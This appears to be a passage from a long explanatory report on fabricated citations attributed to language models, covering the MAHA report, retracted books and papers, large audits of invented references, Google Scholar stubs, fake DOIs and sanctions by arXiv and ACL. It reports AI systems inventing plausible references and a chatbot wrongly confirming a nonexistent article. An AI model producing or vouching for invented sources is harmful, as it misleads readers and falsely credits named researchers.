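In May 2025 a commission under the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic illness in children, which cited more than 500 sources. Margaret Manto, a reporter at the news site NOTUS, received a tip about the citations, she said in a broadcast carried by KSJD (2025). After looking at a couple, she decided to check them all. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* counts seven sources that apparently do not exist.

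One of the nonexistent studies cited in the MAHA report was about adolescent mental health during the pandemic and listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author. The report cited it to support figures for anxiety and depression among teenagers. Keyes learned of the citation when NOTUS contacted her. She said that she and her colleagues had researched the topic, but had not published that paper, in that journal or with those co-authors. She confirmed this to McDuffie and Benadjaoud (2025), in *RFK Jr.'s MAHA report contained nonexistent studies*, and said she was surprised by the apparent error.

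The commission credited Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist, with a paper on the overprescribing of steroids for asthma and used it to support a claim about American children in general. Farber denied writing it. He had done similar research, but only on one insurance programme in Texas, with data from 2011 to 2015, and he called applying those findings to the whole country in 2025 "a tremendous leap of faith". A third researcher, the psychiatrist Robert Findling, denied through his university that he had written an article on drug advertising.

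The health department called the errors minor citation and formatting issues and said the report's substance was unchanged. The administration removed the seven references. PolitiFact found that it had replaced them with real sources and reworded the findings in some places. PolitiFact describes signs of AI use, and plausible titles credited to suitable specialists are typical of references invented by a language model. But the department's statement to NOTUS did not mention AI, and nobody responsible for the report has said how the removed references were made.

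A second case came from the same department a month later, though the evidence that AI was involved is weaker. Lyn Redwood, a former leader of an anti-vaccine group, was due to address the vaccine advisers of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about the preservative thimerosal. Her slides cited a 2008 study of its lasting effects on the brain and named Robert Berman, an emeritus professor in California, as a co-author. Berman told Reuters (*US CDC vaccine presentation cites study that does not exist, author says*, 2025) that he had not published or carried out such a study. He had co-written a study with a similar title, but it appeared in a different journal, used different animals and, he told CNN, found no effect at vaccine levels on the mouse behaviours his team considered relevant to autism. He said he was "concerned and displeased". Retraction Watch, a news site that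 covers errors and misconduct in research, has described the citation as AI-generated, but a person with a poor memory or careless notes could also have produced it.

A researcher learned from a Google Scholar alert that *Mastering Machine Learning*, a Springer Nature textbook, cited him several times for works that did not exist. The researcher, who asked to remain anonymous, told Retraction Watch, which checked 18 of the book's 46 references. Two thirds of those were nonexistent or seriously wrong, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature book on machine learning is full of made-up citations* (2025). Dimitris Kalles, a computer scientist in Greece, confirmed that he had not written a work listed under his name. Yehuda Dar's paper was real, but the book listed it as a journal article when it was an unpublished preprint. That error could make a scholar look as if he had inflated his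 record.

The book's author did not answer when Retraction Watch asked whether he had used a language model. Springer Nature retracted the book within weeks, after failing to verify 25 of the references. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations* (2025) notes that the author did not explicitly say whether he agreed with the retraction.

### Two journal papers

In November 2025 a pharmacy journal published an article criticizing PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, as open to misuse. Five of the article's 17 references do not appear to exist. One credits a *Nature* article to Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch and a volunteer director of PubPeer's foundation. Others are credited to Elisabeth Bik and David Vaux, who investigate errors in published research, and to the Stanford professor John Ioannidis. Retraction Watch reported the case in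 *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025). The report is partly about Retraction Watch's own people, but anyone can check the references.

The paper's last author, who is also the journal's editor-in-chief, said that two co-authors had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes. This confirms that they used AI on the reference list, but not that ChatGPT invented the articles. The journal added a note warning readers of concerns about the paper.

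False references can make work for people they do not name. In a 2026 case, a clinician at a hospital in Sheffield, England, could not find two sources cited in a paper on recovery after bowel surgery and asked the librarian, Jessica Waite, for help. Waite looked up the journal issues and found other articles in their place, then checked the whole list. Twelve of the 14 references did not exist. The author told Retraction Watch that she had used AI while drafting and had submitted the wrong version. She then sent a new list of 21 sources, but the site could verify only four of them. All 25 sources in her third list appeared to be real. She said the paper's claims had not changed. Springer Nature, which publishes the journal, was still investigating.

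### Comparing the harms

Several of the people named objected most to what their names were used to support. Berman has the clearest grievance, because a speaker arguing that thimerosal is dangerous credited him with a study that does not exist, when his real study had found no such effect. Farber rejected the commission's generalisation, and MacLeod's team had never had the data for the conclusion attributed to it. All three described the problem themselves, so this harm is documented. Carney may have a similar complaint, but the contrast between his article and Deloitte's use of it comes from a reporter's enquiry. Keyes disowned the paper but did not tell NOTUS that the figures were wrong.

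False attribution to judges is a greater danger to people who rely on the law than to the judges themselves. A reader who trusted Deloitte's quotation would have believed that a court had explained its reasoning in a case that ended by agreement, though nobody has shown that an official acted on it. The harm to judges' reputations that concerned Castel has also not been shown to have happened, but his concern was reasonable because he had seen a page of nonsense attributed to Jordan.

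The measurable losses fell mostly on those who had used or published the material. Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm paid $5,000, Deloitte gave up about a fifth of its Australian fee, Hancock's side lost his testimony, and Buscaglia lost a client. The accounts describe surprise, irritation and some time spent on denials among the people named, but no lost job, grant or book sale.

That is weak evidence that there were no such losses. Reporters usually spoke to these people soon after the discovery, before much could have happened, and an official who thought less of Keyes because of a false citation would have had no reason to tell her. PEN America points out that the reading list took up space where real novels might have appeared, a harm that is hard to measure. Makkai, however, was able to make some use of the attention. Most of the people who spoke publicly were also well established, and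 newspapers printed their denials. The fear that a junior scholar would not be believed is plausible, but none of these cases tests it.

The corrections mostly served readers and clients. Only Castel made those responsible write to the people they had named. Springer Nature's retraction notice reprints the 25 references the publisher could not verify, so the false credits now appear in both the notice and the book.

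## How many invented references are published and whose names they carry

Two very large audits of published references appeared in May 2026. Both found a steep rise in references to works that do not exist, but one implies more than twenty times as many such references in biomedical papers as the other.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from four collections. Three hold mainly preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and the study used a random tenth of its recent papers.

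### Estimating invented references from the excess

A program took the title from each reference and looked for it in an index built from OpenAlex and a similar database, Semantic Scholar. This matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest cited websites or other non-academic sources, or had titles the program had cut in the wrong place. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove the non-academic entries, which left 2.33% of references unmatched. Better title extraction reduced that to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a matching record or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

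The last rule probably misses some invented references. A nonexistent article that many papers already cite, like the one on education governance that Spennemann studied, could pass as real.

The references still unmatched at the end include genuine works that the databases lack. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not judge each one, and counted as invented only the increase in the unmatched share over its level before language models came into wide use. That share was fairly stable until late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from the middle of 2024.

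Suppose that 1.00% of references were unmatched before and 1.39% are now. Out of 100,000 references, 1,390 have no match, but 1,000 of those would have had none anyway. The other 390 are the excess, so the share of unmatched references that are probably invented is

$$\frac{1.39 - 1.00}{1.39} \approx 28\%$$

The method cannot identify which 390 references are invented. Its estimate also depends on the rate of ordinary errors staying the same. If that rate had risen to 1.10% for some unrelated reason, only 290 references would be invented, or 21% of the unmatched ones.

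The 1.00% is made up for the example, but 0.39% is Zhao and colleagues' estimate of the excess for arXiv in August 2025. They estimate 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.27% for PubMed Central and 1.91% for SSRN. That month, the four collections together had about 12,700 invented references, nearly two thirds of them in PubMed Central. If the trend held until December, the total for 2025 was 146,932, though the estimation method isn't precise enough for the last few digits to mean much.

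Bulk audits can produce badly wrong results when software misreads reference lists. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its earlier finding that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers could not be resolved. The program had joined identifiers to the text after them, dropped the spaces in titles and read pieces of tables as references. Subtracting a pre-2023 baseline removes most errors of this kind, because software misread reference lists then too.

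There is also some evidence that language models are behind the increase. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and they found the same pattern in individual papers. The correlation is moderate and doesn't establish what caused any single invented reference.

Invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references, up to a tenth of the list, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Blocking a few wholly fabricated papers would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

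### Whose names appear

Since nobody knows which unmatched references are invented, the researchers could not simply look up the people credited in the invented ones. They gave each unmatched reference a probability *p* of being invented, which depends on its date, and a probability *q* = 1 − *p* of being an ordinary matching failure. Matched references got zero for both. They then fitted an equation of this form:

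$$y = \beta p + \theta q + \text{field} + \text{date} + \text{constant} + \text{error}$$

Here *y* is some characteristic, such as how much the credited author has published. The field and date terms adjust for differences between disciplines and over time. The coefficient β is the difference in *y* between invented references and comparable real ones.

For example, suppose ordinary unmatched references credit authors who average 20 publications. Later, when 28% of unmatched references are invented, the average for all unmatched references is 24.2. The ordinary ones contribute 0.72 × 20 = 14.4 to that average, so the invented ones must contribute the other 9.8. The authors they credit must therefore average 9.8 / 0.28 = 35 publications.

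In a study of arXiv papers, Zhao and colleagues found that authors listed in invented references were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any existing researcher's profile. Some invented references therefore name nobody in particular, though the 22.2% is a relative difference, not the share of names that are made up. Researchers whose names did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in comparable real references.

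The share of credited people with male names was also 6.4 percentage points higher (7.6% in relative terms), which implies a rise from about 84% to about 91%. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

Many researchers share a name, so Zhao and colleagues matched a name to a person only if the citing paper was close in subject to that person's real work. Someone with 200 papers passes that test more easily than someone with five, which could inflate the share of prolific researchers in the results if the comparison group did not go through the same filter. But one would expect models to favour prominent researchers anyway, since they are more likely to generate names that appear often in a field's literature. Real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors, which suggests that the preference extends to works that exist.

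Papers with invented references tend to come from less experienced researchers. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and on SSRN 73.2% fewer. So less experienced researchers are mostly giving false credit to people who need it least, though we can learn little from these averages about any junior researchers who are named.

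### The *Lancet* audit

Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who works on AI in health care, began the second audit after a journal editor caught a nonexistent reference in a commentary he had written. He told 林 (2026), in the Chinese-language interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish the commentary and had checked every reference.

His team's audit, published as a letter in *The Lancet*, covers 2.47 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. The team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according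 to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

Topaz and his colleagues looked for individual fakes. They counted a reference only if its DOI or PubMed number belonged to a different work and its title was missing from the major databases, according to Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). A language model then helped screen out false alarms, and people checked a sample. Topaz told 林 that 91% of the references flagged this way were fabricated. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about the methods.

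In the worst paper Topaz described, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and all 18 credited real experts in the paper's field. Most affected papers (91%) had just one or two fabricated references. Review articles, which summarise earlier research and feed into clinical guidelines, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers.

### Why the two audits differ so much

Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each. If 0.27% of those are invented, that makes 0.14 per paper, or nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. This is about 24 times the rate in the *Lancet* audit, which found 56.9 per 10,000 papers in early 2026, even though the problem had had several more months to grow by then.

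Most of the gap probably comes from what each team set out to measure. Zhao and colleagues estimate an excess across a whole population, so they don't have to prove that any given reference is fake. Topaz's team had to confirm each case and could only start from references with a DOI or PubMed number, which excluded some 28 million references, almost a quarter of the total. Any invented references among those were never checked. An invented reference with a DOI that leads nowhere, like the false reference to Cabanac's work, may not have been checked either. Practical Neurology notes that the team measured how many of the flagged references were fake, but not how many fakes it missed.

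The gap is smaller if we count papers instead of references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose by at least 2 percentage points in every collection, which is more than five times the rate of one in 277 (0.36%).

A third count suggests that the *Lancet* audit did miss most cases. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, to screen just over 4,000 publications that five large publishers released in 2025. The company ranked the publications by how closely their reference errors resembled those in 20,000 papers it had generated with AI. *Nature*'s reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 remained unclear.

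That is 1.6% of the sample, about seven times the *Lancet* rate for 2025, although the sample covers all subjects, not only biomedicine. If the same share held across the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would have an invalid reference. The true share in the sample is probably higher, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand.

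So the *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is a better guide to the scale, but it could be much too high or much too low.

### Conferences and wrong-author references

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from six language technology conferences in the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP series, held in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious reference, and the researchers checked each of these papers by hand, stopping when they found an invented reference. They found 295 papers with invented references, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. More than half of the 295 came from EMNLP 2025.

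This figure is also a minimum, because the search covered only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own venues. The hand check showed that nine out of ten papers the software had flagged were fine.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report a higher rate in *Phantom References* for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security. In 2025, about one paper in twenty at each conference had at least two references that were probably invented. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they also count real works with a substantially wrong list of authors.

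| Source | Papers | Share with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit, in Retraction Watch | Biomedical, early 2026 | 0.36% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | at least 1.6% |
| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium, 2026 | 2.3% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | about 5% with two or more |

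In their small computing-education study, Denny and colleagues started from 113,588 references, picked out 464 for a manual search and confirmed 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. Of those 30, 17 listed the wrong authors, and a method that checks only titles would have accepted them. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a large conference in the field, the number of hallucinated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

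Zhao and colleagues expect such cases to be relatively few. Thirty references from one field can't show whether they are right, particularly as Denny and colleagues found almost half of their candidates by searching for mismatched authors. But if wrong-author references are anywhere near as common in other fields, the large audits leave out many people with grounds to complain, including every author whose name the model replaced.

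### What screening catches

Volunteer moderators screen papers for suitability before they appear on arXiv. Zhao and colleagues, who include arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators do not systematically check references, so they were probably rejecting these papers for other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references were in papers that the moderators accepted.

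Journals seem to do little better at removing invented references from the papers they accept. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had a lower rate than the rest, and the least influential tenth had a higher one, with no clear pattern in between.

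Joe Shockman, the head of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that his software flags about ten times as many problem references in submitted manuscripts as in published papers, which suggests that publishers stop a large proportion. Shockman sells the software, but his finding is compatible with the bioRxiv one. The bioRxiv sample contains only preprints that a journal later published, so it leaves out those that no journal accepted. Editors may reject many manuscripts with invented references but rarely correct the references in the ones they accept. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

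Checking every reference by computer is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost at about four US cents per paper in one scan with their tool, RefChecker. Dealing with false alarms is harder. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which they had confirmed as problematic. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 genuine references. At that rate, a paper with 40 genuine references would give an editor about 20 false alarms. The most lenient tool, HalluCiteChecker, wrongly flagged 20 genuine references and missed 15 problematic ones. An automatic penalty based on any of these tools would punish many careful authors.

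### Sanctions in 2026

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors whose papers show that they did not check a language model's output. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", and gave invented references as one example. A section chair must confirm the decision and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. All co-authors who agreed to be on the paper share responsibility. After the year, arXiv may accept only work that has passed peer review elsewhere, typically until the author has submitted three such papers.

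Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

Several conferences went further and rejected papers. The organisers of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, told Naddaf and Quill that about 1,000 submissions contained flagged references and that they rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference. GPTZero, which supplies the checking software for EMNLP 2026, says the conference will run every reference through the software and have senior organisers verify what it flags. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and bar all the paper's authors from EMNLP until after 2027.

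The harshest case was ACL 2026, where a last check found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers. Human experts confirmed the problem in each paper, and the organisers withdrew the acceptances, although some authors had probably booked their travel. ACL said that citing a nonexistent work was a clear violation of its ethics policy, whether a person or a language model had produced the reference. The authors have to resubmit through the normal process.

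In a paper that ACL published in the same 2026 proceedings, Sakai and colleagues had argued against penalties of this kind, because authors sometimes copy a false reference from Google Scholar in good faith and reviewers had accepted the papers for their actual contribution. They would prefer to give authors checking tools and encourage corrections. They are right that a false reference doesn't prove that the author used AI, but the organisers' position doesn't depend on that. An author who had tried to open the cited work would have found that it wasn't there.

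Journals have no common rule for handling invented references. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. Two former editors of leading medical journals argued in *The Lancet* that published papers with such references should be retracted in every case. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction is more proportionate when one or two incidental references are false. For the person named, a prompt correction may be just as good as a retraction, as long as it removes the reference.

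Some journals have retracted papers with invented references. The Chinese-language article *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that *PNAS* retracted in July. Its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. Their use of AI to make a figure also broke the journal's rules.

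There is little evidence yet on whether any of this deters people. Both large audits use data from before arXiv's new rule. Topaz's team found that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by February 2026, so an author then ran little risk. In October, after submissions had doubled in two years (Gault, 2026), arXiv also limited authors to two submissions a month (Gooding, 2026). It still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many of them had invented references.

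Checking references before publication has had the clearest effect so far. ACL already required authors to verify their references, but more than 100 accepted papers broke the rule, and a final check kept them out of the proceedings. A year earlier, ACL 2025 had no such check and published 86 papers with invented references. Suspending authors after publication may discourage carelessness, but by then the false references are already circulating under other people's names.

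## How citation databases record works that do not exist

In December 2025, a paper submitted to a journal that Ben Williamson edits cited an article by him that does not exist. The reference gave the title "Education governance and datafication", the year 2021, and a volume and page range in the *European Educational Research Journal*. Williamson has published in that journal and writes about all three subjects in the title. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, a post on his blog Code Acts in Education, Williamson (2026) writes that he searched Google for the title and found it again, attributed to a different journal, with the year 2022 and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva. The two have written together, but they did not write this article and have never written together for that journal.

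He then searched Google Scholar, where the article had its own entry. It had 43 citations when the librarian Aaron Tay looked into the case, and Spennemann later collected 137 publications that cite some version of it. Williamson told The Observer that the article had taken on a "life of its own", according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026).

### From a reference list to a citation count

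A citation database collects papers, extracts their references, matches these to the works it already holds and counts the matches. The software does not need to open the cited work at any step. Because it uses only the text of the reference, it cannot distinguish an invented article from a real one that the database lacks.

The software never needs to open the cited work. It uses only the text of the reference, so it cannot distinguish an invented article from a real one that is missing from the database.

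Matching is the hardest step because people abbreviate journal titles in different ways, spell foreign names differently and make typing errors. If the software requires close agreement, real works can lose citations over one wrong initial. Cames van Batenburg (2026), in *A note on notes*, complains that Google Scholar permanently misses important citations, in some cases apparently because the citing paper gives only a link to a preprint and no DOI. Looser rules recover some of these citations, but they also attach some references to works the citing author never meant.

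### When a reference matches nothing

When Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it can create an entry from the reference itself, called a citation stub. The label "CITATION" appears before the title, which usually doesn't link to a text. The stub has no abstract because there is no document to take one from. Its names, title and year, along with any mistakes, come from the papers that cite the work. Tay doubts that every unmatched reference gets a stub and suspects that several papers must cite the same work first.

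Google Scholar lacks many real works, such as books that exist only in print, and a stub lets people see who has cited them. Tay's own blog posts have stubs because scholars have cited them. So a reader can't tell from the label that a work is invented. The stub for "Education governance and datafication" looked much like one for an old report that nobody has scanned.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only the references they can match, and they create no stub records for the rest. Scopus and Web of Science, two large commercial databases, let users search unmatched references, though only through little-known features. Those features would explain how Harzing and Kroonenberg could count the papers in Web of Science that cited Elsevier's made-up sample reference.

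Leaving out unmatched references protects readers but can hide false attributions from the people named. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the company Digital Science told Naddaf and Quill that large databases might not index references that nobody can verify, so their records may differ from the publisher's page. A scholar who looked herself up in such a database would see nothing wrong, while readers of the paper would still see her name on an invented article.

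Stubs for works that seem not to exist are becoming more common. Zhao and colleagues looked up unmatched references in Google Scholar and measured how many already appeared there as references in other papers, without leading to any real publication. The rate has climbed steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections. Some of these entries must be obscure but genuine works, but those can hardly explain a sudden rise, because scholars cited obscure works before 2024 too.

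This trend will make audits harder, because more invented works will pass checks that accept any title several papers have cited. Human readers face the same difficulty. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues examined more than 3,200 papers on AI in education and related subjects and found 69 with at least one reference they could not verify. They were most surprised that a nonexistent article can appear in a scholarly search once other papers have cited it. Many researchers, they write, assume that anything in Google Scholar exists.

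### When a reference matches the wrong work

An invented reference can also raise the citation count of a real article. Williamson and Piattoeva published on related subjects in 2019 and 2020. Software with loose matching rules might treat "Education governance and datafication" as a garbled reference to one of those works and add the citation to that work's count. Loose matching can also raise a stub's citation count. Tay thinks it likely that some of the 43 citations were slightly different invented references that Google Scholar had grouped together.

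Cabanac's case seems to show loose matching to a real work. Google Scholar linked the garbled reference in the dental journal to one of his publications. The match was arguably right, since the journal later corrected the reference to cite his preprint. But when a model has combined pieces of several works, no match is right, and someone receives the citation by accident. That person may never notice, because a wrong match just adds one to the citation count of a familiar article. A stub is easier to notice because it displays a title that its supposed author can recognise as false.

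### Where the Williamson article came from

Tay found that some papers citing the nonexistent "Education governance and datafication" are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so a chatbot may not have made up the title. He thinks people may have produced those references the old way, by misremembering a title, merging two similar papers or copying someone else's list unchecked. A 2003 study that he cites estimated that only about 20% of authors read the papers they cite.

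Tay treats the 2019 citations as proof that Google Scholar's weakness is older than generative AI, though he warns that the citing papers come from very poor sources, so their dates may be wrong. Their dates are also doubtful because the two versions of the reference that Williamson quotes are dated 2021 and 2022, and a paper published in 2019 is unlikely to have cited either. The papers dated 2019 may have cited a version with an earlier year, or Google Scholar may have attached some other reference to the stub. Otherwise their dates are wrong.

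Backdating happens on a large scale elsewhere. The 1,655 Zenodo records that Brzozowski and Chung traced to two nonexistent journals have publication dates from 2020 to 2023, which uploaders choose themselves. DataCite, the agency that registers Zenodo's DOIs, adds its own registration date, which uploaders cannot alter. For 99% of the records, that date is in March or April 2026.

This makes the year printed on an obscure paper weak evidence of its actual date, though it doesn't prove that anyone backdated the papers citing Williamson. Someone could check the registration dates of those papers' DOIs, if they have any. Spennemann's experiment with AI-written essays shows at most that a model can produce the reference, not that a model produced it first.

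### Fake papers with real DOIs

A careful reader who looks for a stub's DOI will find none and become suspicious, but each of the Zenodo records has a genuine DOI. Anyone with a free account can create a DOI on Zenodo, as 404 Media notes. The DOI shows that someone registered a record, but proves nothing about the journal or authors listed in it.

Brzozowski and Chung found one or two such uploads a month through 2025, then 991 in March 2026 alone, which suggests an automated process. They searched by journal title rather than author, so their method did not favour the names that models tend to invent. "Elena Vasquez" was still the most common author name, followed by "Liam Chen". But each appears on fewer than 5% of the records, which also list many names that the researchers had not seen models use often.

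Not creating stubs does not protect a database from these records, because they give it something to match. Semantic Scholar already has an author page, with two papers, for "Elara Voss", a name that GPT models often use. It is less clear how far the Zenodo records have spread. Brzozowski and Chung show that any database that collects DOI records could take them in, but this is not evidence that many have. Such papers do not necessarily attract citations, either. One profile on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, listed 35 papers in May 2026, several of them with invented co-authors, and none had been cited.

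### How web search keeps an invented article in circulation

The free version of ChatGPT wrongly confirmed to Tay that "Education governance and datafication" was a real article. The error arises because search engines return pages that contain the requested words. When an article doesn't exist, the pages that contain its title are mostly reference lists, and the model may take them as evidence that the article is real. If the user then cites it in a paper, the next search can return that paper too. Tay compares this to published sources repeating a Wikipedia error and Wikipedia's editors then citing those sources to support it.

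The paid version, which reasons for longer before it answers, sometimes identified the article as fake because it found a post on the social network Bluesky in which the supposed authors had exposed it. It reached other conclusions when Tay worded the question differently. OpenAI has since released newer models, but any model that searches the open web encounters the same pages. A public denial evidently helps, but the person named must first know about the fake article, and her one post is outnumbered by dozens of papers that treat the article as real.

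Chatbots rarely access the stubs directly, because Google Scholar blocks automated visitors. Tay describes several ways the information spreads beyond Google Scholar, including through library search systems, reference managers and academic networking sites. Research tools that search only OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar avoid the stubs, but not fake papers with DOIs.

Training may create a second loop. Zhao and colleagues warn that developers train models on the same open-access papers that now contain invented references, so future models could learn them. Tay thinks this will probably have little effect, because any one false reference is a tiny share of the training data. Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 reliably recalled only heavily cited papers supports him. Tay had seen no direct test, but suggests checking whether models are unusually likely to reproduce well-known phantom references that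 predate the AI era. Elsevier's sample reference would be a good candidate.

### The cost in time and the effect on citation counts

Inside Higher Ed's *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* (2026) reports that in early 2026 an education professor asked Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore, who often work together, for a copy of a 2023 paper on online teaching that they had never written. He had wanted to share it with his students.

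Librarians also get requests for invented works. SDSU Library's *What is an AI hallucination?* says that staff often see them when students try to find a book or article. Many journal websites let a library add a button beside each reference that links to the library's own catalogue. Tay explains that if the reference is invented, the button still opens what looks like a real catalogue record, from which the reader can request a copy through interlibrary loan. A librarian then has to search for a work that doesn't exist. How common this is probably varies by institution. Tay says the problem no longer seems serious at his, but other librarians' posts suggest that it is still large elsewhere.

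Invented references could also distort how institutions judge researchers. Reese Richardson (2025), writing about a scheme for selling citations, points to research suggesting that hiring decisions rely on Google Scholar's counts more than on any other source. Citation sellers offer to raise a customer's h-index, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* works with at least *h* citations each.

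A single stub can raise this index by at most one. If a scholar with an h-index of 20 gains a stub with 43 citations, her index rises to 21 only if each of the 20 works that count towards it has at least 21 citations. The same stub could raise a beginner's index from 3 to 4, and its 43 citations might outnumber all his real ones. But because people do buy citations, a hiring committee that found dozens of them pointing to a nonexistent paper might suspect him of fraud.

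Averaged over all researchers, the distortion is probably slight as well. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.39% of references on arXiv in August 2025 were invented. At that rate, a researcher named in 1,000 references a year would have about four invented ones among them, and many of those would never enter a citation count. Zhao and colleagues measured whom the invented references name, but not how much the false credit raised anyone's citation count or whether it influenced a decision about a job or a grant. The effect on careers is therefore less certain than the effect on counts.

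### What a named person can get corrected

A citation database has a stub record for a nonexistent work because papers cite it, so the place to start correcting the record is the journal that printed the reference. The other organisations can change only their own part of the record.

| Whom to ask | What can change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The journal | It can correct the reference or retract the paper | The same reference in other papers |
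| Crossref, where most journals register their DOIs | The stored reference list, once the publisher sends a new one | The text of the paper |
| A repository such as Zenodo | The operator can take down a fake record | The DOI, which normally leads to a removal notice, and copies in other databases |
| ORCID, a register of researchers | The person's own list of works, which she controls | Entries everywhere else |
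| Google Scholar | The person's own profile, from which she can delete the entry | The stub in search results |

Crossref has no record of the invented article to delete, since nobody registered a DOI for it. The article appears there only in the reference lists that publishers supply, and Crossref relies on those publishers to fix mistakes. Google Scholar compiles its entries automatically and generally refers people who report errors back to the source. A researcher can show a sceptical employer that her ORCID list omits the false title, but this can't prove much because she wrote the list herself.

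A cooperative journal can correct its own copy fairly quickly. The dental journal took about two months to correct the reference to Cabanac's work. In March 2026, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, that a paper in the journal had falsely cited her and five other scholars. The editor apologised and said that the journal had retracted the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). Richardson had not known about the reference. She praised the editor for informing everyone who might have been harmed, and suspects that most such citations never come to light.

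Clearing false references takes far more work for the person named than for an editor who already has the list and has to write to only six people. To clear "Education governance and datafication" from the record, Williamson would have to contact the publishers of well over a hundred works, some of them very poor outlets by Tay's account. Many might never reply. Topaz told 林 that the affected biomedical papers stay in the public databases without any warning, and that other papers continue to cite them.

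Other researchers can do some of this work. Michał Wójcik, who recently completed a PhD in neuroscience, samples references from Crossref and uses software to look for mismatched details. He told Naddaf and Quill that he had found more than 500 papers with DOIs that were broken or belonged to something else, checked them by hand and reported them on PubPeer. A comment there does not need the publisher's consent and warns anyone who looks up the paper. But it does not change the reference list, so Google Scholar can keep counting the citation.

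## Invented quotations in news and books

Invented quotations are harder to check than invented references, because nobody keeps an index of everything people have said. Someone has to search the book or speech a quotation supposedly came from, or ask the person it is attributed to. That is presumably why the large audits cover references and not quotations.

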